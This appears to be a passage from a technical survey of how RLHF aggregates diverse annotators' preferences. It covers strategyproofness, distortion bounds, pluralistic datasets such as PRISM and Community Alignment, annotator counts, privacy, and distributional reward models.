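Estimating a separate reward for each annotator before combining the rewards doesn't solve the problem, because annotators can still gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this with both of the methods for diverse annotators that they examined. They show that under one method, a single dishonest annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, this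 annotator disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total utility. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options. Either can be very bad for everyone else. Under further assumptions, the researchers come close to strategyproofness with a smaller loss of utility by taking the median of the annotators' estimated preferences on each feature.

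*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that picks one annotator at random and follows that person's preferences. This lottery also removes the incentive to lie, because an annotator's report matters only if they are picked, and then they want it to be accurate.

All this assumes that annotators care how the model behaves and can guess how others will vote. Contractors paid to compare answers on many unrelated topics probably have little reason to vote strategically. An organised group of users whose feedback trains a chatbot they use every day might have more.

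### When votes reveal average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues divide each person's utility for an answer into the population's average and that person's deviation from it. The single reward ranks answers by average utility if the deviations are independent across answers, have the same distribution for every answer, and meet a mild condition that excludes unusual distributions. Under these conditions, an answer with a higher average does better against every other answer, so it has a higher Borda count.

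Lapses of attention may meet this condition, but differences in taste often won't. An annotator who likes long answers will value all long answers more than the average person does, so the deviations aren't independent. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied. The Pell Grant example violates the condition in another way, because nobody deviates from the average on the answer that leaves the grant out, while a small group deviates a lot on the one that mentions it.

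Aouad and colleagues need only a weaker condition, that deviations are symmetric, meaning people are as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it. For each pair of answers, most people then prefer the one with the higher average utility. The standard fit can still rank the answers wrongly, and they propose a training objective that avoids this. They tested it on simulated people modelled on real ones, without assuming symmetry. The standard fit disagreed with the population's average preference on 12% of comparisons, and their method disagreed on 8%.

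A developer can't tell from the votes whether conditions like these hold. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two populations that choose between A and B. In the first, half the people gain 3 units from B instead of A and the other half lose 1, so B is better by 1 unit on average. In the second, half gain 1 unit and half lose 3, so B is worse by 1 unit on average. Both populations split their votes evenly, however many votes the developer collects, so an algorithm has to give the same ranking for both and is wrong about at least one. People in this example always pick what they prefer, but Shirali and colleagues prove the same impossibility result for any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry.

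If annotators could report their utilities as numbers, ordinary regression would recover the average, but only if an 8 from one annotator meant the same as an 8 from another.

### What extra information makes possible

The impossibility result applies to anonymous votes. Shirali and colleagues therefore asked what a developer could learn by recording more about the annotators, and found that even knowing which pairs of votes came from the same person helps.

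If people's reward gaps vary, the overall vote is usually closer to 50% than the average gap would suggest. Developers can estimate the variance from pairs of votes by the same person and use it to correct for this, at least approximately. In the funeral speech example, the same person picks the joke twice with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if everyone leans toward it equally, and 0.7 if the annotators form two fixed camps. The extra 0.21 shows that the annotators differ. Nobody has to repeat a comparison, because a model can learn how one person's choices are related from pairs of votes on different prompts. Shirali and colleagues add this correction to DPO, which brings the policy closer to the average reward but doesn't guarantee an exact match.

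An exact method needs more data. Suppose the population consists of a few equally large types of people, each with its own reward, and one person of each type votes on every comparison. The developer keeps only the unanimous votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a unanimous vote favours A are

exp(sum of the types' reward gaps),

so the average gap is the logarithm of the odds divided by the number of types. If three types have gaps of 2, 2 and −1 in favour of A, unanimous votes favour A by exp(3), or about 20 to 1. Dividing ln 20 by 3 gives an average gap of 1, which is correct.

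This method discards every comparison on which the types disagree, which would be 78% of the comparisons in the example just given. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly and recovers the average reward has to discard these comparisons. The method also relies on people sometimes voting against their own preference. If the two groups in the Pell Grant example always voted for what they preferred, no vote would be unanimous.

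A more practical proposal is to train a separate preference model for each annotator type, average their rewards, and relabel the data with the average. This uses every vote, but it requires more training, and the developer must know each annotator's type.

The researchers tested the unanimity method by training a Llama model on simulated votes from three types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard preference model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous votes agreed on 93.9%. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. They generated votes for each comparison until all three types agreed, which a developer couldn't do with real annotators.

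### How far RLHF can fall short

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much average utility a policy can lose when its developer sees only comparisons. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 2 means that users could be getting only half the average utility that was achievable.

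In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a gap of s times the difference in utility. (The researchers write β for s, but here β already stands for the training penalty.) When s is large, people reliably pick the answer they prefer even if the difference is small, so their votes reveal little about how strongly they prefer it. If someone picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, s is ln 99, or about 4.6.

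When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s)),

which is about 2.34 for s = 4.6. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets a tiny utility from every answer except the special one. If the groups are the right size, every pair of answers splits the vote evenly. The special answer's average utility is then 2.34 times that of any other, but nothing in the votes identifies it.

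Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a policy that no other policy would beat in a vote, achieves this lower bound. RLHF does worse. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at least about s when s is large, and at most the square of the formula above, which is about 5.5 for s = 4.6.

If the policy has to stay near the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, a popular answer C appears in almost every comparison, but the starting model hardly ever writes it. The policy can't move far enough to write C often, so the choice is effectively between A and B. Their rewards depend almost entirely on how they did against C, so a tiny minority that loves B can give it the higher reward, even though A has a far higher average utility.

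Haghtalab also co-wrote the main reply to this result. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and the answers that the starting model writes. They study a version of RLHF that limits how large rewards can get. In a representative setting, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to s × m, where m is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two sets. If the two sets match, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. They therefore argue that differences in users' preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down. The result also suggests collecting votes on answers written by the starting model as a precaution.

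The reply makes the exponential result much less worrying for developers who do this, but the lower bound of about s/2 still applies to every method that uses one anonymous comparison per person. Both results describe worst cases. In simulations by Aouad and colleagues and by Shirali and colleagues, the standard preference model ranked about one pair in ten differently from the true average. That may be closer to what a developer would typically see, though both studies used simulated people.

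Low distortion for the whole population doesn't guarantee low distortion for each group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that a policy can achieve the same optimal bound for every group at once if it is given each user's group memberships. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their method.

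### Is average utility the right standard?

The distortion results count any loss of average utility as a failure, which assumes that a developer should maximise the average. The best-known argument for this is a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Wojtowicz and colleagues explain, if society's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Shirali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the fact that choices reveal only differences in reward. A weighted sum is the only rule they find whose ranking doesn't depend on the unknown starting level of each person's rewards.

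Neither argument determines what the weights should be. Even equal weights, which seem fair, need a common scale of utility, and votes don't provide one. Under Bradley-Terry, a person's reward gap measures how consistently they choose. Someone who picks the politer answer 95% of the time has a gap of 2.9, and someone who picks it 73% of the time has a gap of 1. They may care equally about politeness, and the second person may just be less attentive. Averaging their rewards would still give the first person almost three times as much influence.

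Even with a common scale, maximising average utility gives a lot of power to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Suppose 20% of users badly want a chatbot to praise a political leader and would gain 10 units each, while the other 80% would be mildly annoyed and lose 1 each. The numbers are the same as in the Pell Grant example, so anyone who would decide that case by average utility must also accept the praise.

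An average also doesn't show how utility is distributed. Shirali and colleagues describe three groups of equal size that want summaries of different lengths. A long summary gives one group 4 units of utility and the others nothing, and a short one does the same for a different group. A medium one gives every group 1 unit. The long and short summaries have the higher average, 1.33 against 1, but DPO prefers the medium one. They call this "mediocrity promotion" and count it against DPO. A developer who wanted every group to get something might well choose the medium summary.

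Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a diverse population. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer could maximise total utility while limiting the harm to any individual or group. Shirali and colleagues regard the choice between such rules as a policy decision, and note that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

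The choice also depends on which of Coyne's roles the annotators have. If they hold authority, equal votes may be essential, and a method that counts some people's votes ten times because they feel strongly would be hard to defend. The low-income students' complaint would then be about who sits on the panel, or whether a majority should decide what a minority gets to read. If the annotators supply evidence about what helps students, the low-income students know more about the grant's value, and the other 80% of the votes mostly show that the information is useless to people who can't apply. A chatbot that knew a student's family income could mention the grant only to those who might qualify.

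## What the data must record for disagreement to be learned

No method can learn a disagreement that the data doesn't contain. Ideally, several annotators judge each item, identifiers link each person's judgements, and the candidate answers differ in ways that people disagree about. Many preference datasets lack at least one of these features.

With few annotators, a developer may not notice a disagreement. If 70% of a population prefers one of two answers, three people drawn at random will be unanimous 37% of the time, five people 17% of the time, and ten people 3% of the time.

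Annotator identifiers show whether disagreements about different items come from the same people. Suppose 30% of annotators reject a joke in a funeral speech and 30% reject one in a letter to a bank. Without identifiers, the developer can't tell whether these are the same annotators. Identifiers also help a model estimate how opinion divides on a prompt that only one person has judged, because the model can use how that person and others judged similar prompts. The developer still needs several votes on some prompts to check these estimates.

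*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a participant, but only one person judged each set of answers, so the data don't directly show two people disagreeing about the same answer. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts, and the researchers encouraged them to raise controversial topics or matters they cared about. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each of the 68,371 ratings carries a pseudonymous identifier linking it to a profile of the participant's background and views on how models should behave.

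### Candidate answers that are too alike

Annotators can choose only among the replies they see. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some annotators would prefer a reply that draws on faith, and others a secular one. If every reply is secular, the first group will have to choose by length or tone, and the data will show no disagreement about religion.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) tested whether models' answers vary enough to reveal such differences. The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose one of four answers to each. Three answers expressed different values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

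Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. A person's score on the first dimension was the average of their choices, with a secular choice counting as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0. The second dimension was scored the same way.

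People's scores varied widely within every country, though these dimensions did not explain differences between countries. The researchers also scored 21 models, all from early 2025 or before, on their answers to the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions.

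The 41% may understate how many people agree with the models, because the main analysis leaves out choices of the ordinary Llama answer, which usually leaned the same way as the other models. Participants chose that answer 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. When the researchers included these choices, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular values. The exclusion also left only about three choices behind an American participant's score on each dimension, so some of the variation between people is probably chance.

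The evidence that models' answers are too similar is stronger. When the researchers sampled four answers to a prompt from the same model, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably increase the variety of values. GPT-4o classified the answers, and in a test it had agreed with 80% to 91% of the researchers' labels. The lean away from traditional and survival values was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards those values.

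### Asking for four different answers at once

The usual method samples each answer independently, so a model with a strong habit repeats it. If each answer has probability q of being traditional, the chance of at least one in four is

1 − (1 − q)⁴.

A result of 15% corresponds to a q of about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 independent answers to have a 60% chance of getting at least one that is traditional.

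Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes others of the same kind less likely to appear in the set. It raised average coverage from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the prompt mentioned neither kind of value.

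They then tested what a model could learn from each kind of data. They paired opening prompts from PRISM with three sets of answers: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and varied answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always preferred one of the four values. The researchers trained models on its choices, then used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers before and after training. The table gives the win rates for the smaller of two Llama models after DPO training, where 50% means no change.

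| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | PRISM's answers from 21 models | One model, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Across four training methods and both models, the varied answers beat PRISM's original answers in 31 of 32 comparisons. The researchers' claim that standard methods fail on PRISM's answers is a little too strong, since the models did learn something about self-expression and survival. The experiment didn't test the choices of PRISM's participants, because GPT-4o chose in their place. It shows that even a perfectly consistent annotator can't teach a model much by choosing between similar answers. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit of varied answers is less certain for other kinds of disagreement, because they measured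 only these two dimensions.

Varied answers may also have a drawback, because asking a model for answers it would rarely give makes the compared answers differ from its ordinary ones. Oko and colleagues blame this kind of mismatch for RLHF's worst losses. Developers therefore have to balance learning about more preferences against staying close to the model's ordinary answers.

### The Community Alignment dataset

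The same researchers used varied answers to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the five countries in the survey. Annotators chose their favourite of four answers and were told to give only their personal opinion. In the first turn of a conversation, one of the four was an ordinary answer. Annotators began with prepared prompts, which many people judged, and then wrote their own. They also explained 44% of their choices in writing. The table compares the dataset with PRISM and with HH, Anthropic's earlier helpfulness and harmlessness dataset.

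| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Records individual annotators' choices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

Community Alignment has more annotators per prompt and more judgements from each person than PRISM, which makes it better suited to studying individual differences. MultiPref already had four annotators for every pair, although Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe Community Alignment as the first preference dataset in which several annotators judge the same prompt.

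The dataset is less useful for the most divisive subjects because the researchers excluded politics, hate speech, health and several other sensitive topics when they generated the prepared prompts. Annotators could raise such topics in their own prompts, but no other annotators voted on those, so there is nothing to compare their votes with. The sample is also more educated than the general population, and everyone needed some English because the task instructions were in English. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education.

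### How many annotators per item

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more items and more annotators per item. In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this choice for testing models, not training them. Using five sets of human labels, they simulated one model whose labels followed the same distribution as people's and another with added errors. They then calculated how many human labels a developer would need to show reliably that the first model was better.

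The best number of annotators per item depends on how the developer measures performance. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, while total variation is the distance between a model's distribution of labels and the annotators'. For chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, accuracy needed at least 1,000 votes, and one annotator per item worked best. Total variation needed only 500 votes, with 80 annotators per item. For toxic comments, accuracy needed 2,500 votes with one annotator per item, and total variation needed 1,000 votes with 120 per item.

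Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the research, that the usual one to five annotators are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. In a companion paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that even five to ten are too few for many common measures.

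The optimal numbers are hard to apply literally. With 120 annotators per item, a budget of 1,000 votes covers only eight comments. That may be enough to tell two simulated models apart, but not to represent the many subjects on which people disagree. The researchers also had no budget to test their recommendations on newly collected data.

Their simulation treated votes on different items as independent, although the same person usually judges many items. If the same K annotators judge every item and some are stricter than others, their strictness shifts the results on all the items together. The resulting variance in the overall average is proportional to 1/K, and adding items doesn't reduce it. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) therefore used annotator identifiers to keep each person's votes together.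 For a measure similar to total variation, the best number of annotators per item rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for the toxic comments. They could test only a few datasets because public ones often omit these identifiers.

More annotators per item are not always better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley et al., 2024) reports more stable rankings of systems from one rating on each document than from two ratings on half as many documents. This is compatible with the Google results, since ranking systems by average quality doesn't require knowing how opinion divides on each document.

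Neither result determines how many annotators a developer needs for training. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites research on soft labels in which the point where adding annotators stops helping depends on the goal. Predicting the full distribution of votes can require a different number of annotators than ranking items by how uncertain they are. A model can also combine evidence from similar prompts during training, so training may require fewer votes per prompt than testing does.

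### Keeping contested comparisons

An early experiment by Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggested that developers who collect several votes can make a mistake by training only on comparisons where annotators agree. They used OpenAI's summarisation data, in which one pair of summaries split 22 annotators evenly and another got a unanimous vote. They trained four preference models on 2,000 comparisons each, chosen for high agreement, low agreement, a spread of agreement levels, or at random.

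The model trained on the spread of agreement levels predicted held-out choices best, and the one trained on low-agreement examples did worst. When Gooding and Mansoor used the preference models to train a summariser, the spread again gave the best results, measured by overlap with reference summaries. They argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on such cases may learn superficial signs of quality.

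The spread did not always do better, however. Its scores correlated at only 0.35 with experts' ratings of factual consistency, compared with 0.75 for the high-agreement set. The random set had a similar mix of agreement levels to the spread but reached 0.69, so something other than agreement must explain part of the difference. The experiment covered only summarisation, and each preference model still gave one score per summary. The results support keeping some contested comparisons, but they don't show that a model can learn who disagrees or why.

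### Cost and privacy

With 10,000 votes, a developer can cover 10,000 prompts once or 1,000 prompts ten times. Quality control adds to the cost. Community Alignment paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, required each to complete ten training tasks, and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. PRISM was much cheaper. Its participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £16,000 for all 1,500. Asking the same person to repeat a comparison uses another vote and provides no information about anyone else, but repeating a small sample might be enough to estimate how consistent annotators are.

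Identifiers are easy to record, but they create a privacy risk. PRISM's profiles include age, religion, ethnicity and country of birth, and a rare combination could identify someone. Anyone who recognised a participant could read all of that person's conversations in the dataset, including those about politics or family. Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent, let participants decline demographic questions and asked them not to give names or addresses. Community Alignment's annotators received a similar warning. These precautions reduce the risk, but a dataset that links many personal statements to one identifier may not be anonymous even with names removed.

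A developer can avoid part of this risk by identifying each annotator only by a random number. These numbers are enough to show which votes came from the same person, and so to use the correction that Shirali and colleagues added to DPO. Checking whether the annotators resemble the wider population, or whether a model serves one group worse than another, also requires demographic data. The developer could keep that data under restricted access and publish the votes without profiles, though outside researchers would then find it harder to check the results.

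## Predicting the spread of judgements

If a dataset has several votes per comparison, a developer can see how the votes split, even without knowing who cast each one. A preference model can then learn to predict the split for answers that nobody has judged. The simplest way is to train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on soft labels.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that such a model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two rewards. But an even vote, which gives a gap of zero, can mean either that annotators see little difference between two responses or that they disagree strongly about them. If two funeral speeches are almost identical, annotators choose more or less at random, and users would be equally happy with either. If only one speech has a joke, which half the annotators love and the other half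 find tasteless, the vote is also even, but either speech will disappoint half the users.

Most datasets have only one vote per comparison, so they don't even provide soft labels. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, filled the gap by asking a Llama model to judge each comparison ten times. They turned its votes into a margin,

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5,

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. Their method, margin regularisation, subtracts m from the reward gap during training, so the loss is

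−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_preferred − r_rejected − m)))).

On a unanimous pair, the gap must be 1 larger to reach the same loss, while nothing changes on an evenly split pair. The model therefore learns larger gaps on pairs where agreement is predictable.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested this on 150 comparisons, for which three annotators estimated how ten people would vote. The correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. The test was small and used estimates instead of real votes. Ten judgements from one language model are also weak evidence about a human population, and Padmakumar and colleagues warn that such judgements could misrepresent users. Even with real votes, the method would give the same small gap to a pair that people are indifferent about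 and a pair that divides them.

### Training on every rating

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping every judgement improves the trained policy. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven language models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

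| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority label | −0.158 |
| One annotator's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all annotators agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. However, averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also removes the disagreement (ratings of 1 and 5 become a 3). This suggests another explanation. An average preserves how toxic people found an answer overall, which a majority label can lose. With so few annotators, the majority label is also often arbitrary, because two people who disagree always tie and the researchers broke ties at random. This may be why the majority label did little better than one person's rating.

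The amount of training data also differed, because requiring full agreement would have removed about 85% of the answers. The study is therefore good evidence against using majority labels from very small panels, but weak evidence that a policy benefits from the disagreement itself. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the policy serves people with different views.

### A mean and a spread for each answer

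A single score per answer can't distinguish an answer that divides annotators from one they all find mediocre. Distributional preference models instead predict a distribution of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions. In the mean-and-variance version, the scores for answer A follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. The standard deviation, called the spread here, measures how far scores typically lie from the mean.

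An annotator prefers A if the score drawn for A is higher than the score drawn for B. If the two draws are independent, their difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B². The probability that the difference is positive is

P(A preferred) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the means differ by 1, two spreads of 0.5 give Φ(1.41), or about 0.92, and two spreads of 1 give Φ(0.71), or about 0.76. Training looks for the means and spreads that make the recorded choices most probable. The spread represents hidden context, so it doesn't disappear as the developer collects more votes.

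An even vote between two answers doesn't reveal their spreads, because answers with equal means each win 50% of the time whatever their spreads are. The model has to learn the spread from comparisons with other answers. Suppose a safe answer and a divisive answer both have a mean of 0, but the safe one has a spread of 0.5 and the divisive one a spread of 2. Against a weak rival with a mean of −1 and a spread of 0.5, the safe answer wins 92% of the time and the divisive one 69%. Against a strong rival with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, the safe answer wins 8% of the time and the divisive one 31%. A divisive answer therefore loses to weak rivals and beats strong ones more often than a safe answer with the same mean.

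Recording how strongly annotators prefer an answer also helps. Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on labels that distinguish ties, slight preferences and significant preferences. Their model treats a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The labels therefore help separate pairs that annotators find about equal, which produce many ties, from divisive pairs, which produce significant preferences in both directions.

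They also dropped the assumption that the two draws are independent, because someone who likes one answer will probably like a similar one. If both spreads are 1 and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls from 2 to 1. With a mean gap of 1, the probability that the answer with the higher mean is preferred then rises from 76% to 84%.

### Fixing the scale with anchors

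Multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves all the formula's predictions unchanged. For example, it predicts the same votes for a mean gap of 1 with spreads of 0.5 as for a gap of 2 with spreads of 1. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone therefore can't determine the scale. The developer can still tell that one answer has twice the spread of another if both are on the same scale. But annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so in principle each prompt could have its own scale. The developer then couldn't tell which of two prompts divides people more.

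Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two anchors, which are thresholds for the quality of a single answer. Each answer gets one label for whether it passes a low threshold τ₁ and another for whether it passes a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of passing, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values for which Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. The two equations then have one solution:

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σ × z₁.

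Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of passing the lower one and a 16% chance of passing the higher one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 0 and the spread is 1. If the chances are 98% and 2%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 0.5.

Preference datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues took them from an existing preference model or from DeepSeek models used as judges. After training on MultiPref, the anchored models chose the right answer in 78% to 82% of pairs on RewardBench, a standard test for preference models. The mean-and-variance model without anchors reached 73%, and a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels reached 72%. On another benchmark, PPE-P, one anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%.

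The gains on RewardBench may come largely from the anchor labels, which give the model information about quality that the others didn't have. The labels also don't measure human disagreement. Each answer gets one score from another model, so part of the learned spread may reflect how hard that score is to predict. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs for slight and significant preferences also fix the scale, but their labels come from people.

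### Two camps and more than one peak

A bell curve describes two opposing camps badly. If half the annotators give an answer 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, the best-fitting curve has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so it peaks at a score that nobody gave. The categorical version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' model avoids this by predicting a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced scores, so it can put half the probability at each end. The chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that A's score is higher, plus half the chance that the two scores are equal.

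*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) allows a distribution of any shape. Its model works like an image generator, starting from random noise and removing it in steps until a score remains. Repeating this many times produces a range of scores. When the researchers compared the predicted distributions with repeated human annotations, the distributions had more distinct peaks where annotators disagreed more.

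The peaks are harder to interpret when the training data contains only comparisons. Wang and colleagues then have to invent scores for the model to learn from, and they place the preferred answer a fixed distance above the rejected one, on opposite sides of zero. An answer that wins half its comparisons would tend to get a peak on each side, even if annotators had chosen at random. This brings back the problem of distinguishing pairs on which annotators are indifferent from pairs on which they strongly disagree.

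Distributional models can also measure hidden context in a whole dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues use

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²),

where the variance of the means shows how much the average score differs from answer to answer. A value of 1 means that the answers themselves account for all the variation in scores, and a lower value means that hidden context accounts for more of it. They tested the measure on their helpfulness and harmlessness data, first separately and then mixed.

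| Training data | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the mixed data, as it should be. But the categorical version's r² for the harmlessness data alone was 0.53, the same as the other version's r² for the mixed data. A developer can therefore use r² to compare datasets if the same type of model is used for each, but no particular value shows that a dataset has too much hidden context.

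### How well models detect divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether preference models recognise pairs of answers that divided annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets in which they had studied the causes of disagreement. Ordinary models mostly did not. One, which they trained to predict average scores on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most saw a tie. When each answer had at least one strong supporter, the gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for a tie.

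The researchers then used AUROC to measure how well each model detected divided pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen pair that isn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For ordinary models, they treated a small reward gap as a sign of division. They also measured accuracy, the share of annotators' choices that each model predicted correctly.

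| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' training | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, Zhang and colleagues' training | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
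| Five-way classification of scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Two much larger ordinary models also scored below chance on MultiPref, with AUROCs of 0.400 and 0.494. Training on all the votes made little difference. The ordinary models may fall slightly below chance because pairs that everyone sees as a tie also have small gaps, so they are wrongly classified as pairs that divide annotators.

The distributional models that Zhang and colleagues trained reached 0.58 to 0.65 with little or no loss of accuracy. This is an improvement, but the result is still modest. In about 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response has at least one strong supporter. If a developer flagged the 15% of pairs that the best model ranks as most divided, about 27% of them would really be divided, assuming the model's scores for divided and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width. Among pairs picked at random, 15%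 would be divided.

Part of the difficulty comes from the test. Four annotators may well agree even when the population is divided, and a perfect model of the population would then seem wrong. However, results on other rating tasks are similar. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and actual variance in three datasets. The predictions clustered around the middle, so they understated the difference between agreed and contested items. Models that predicted the whole distribution of ratings often did better than those that predicted the variance directly.

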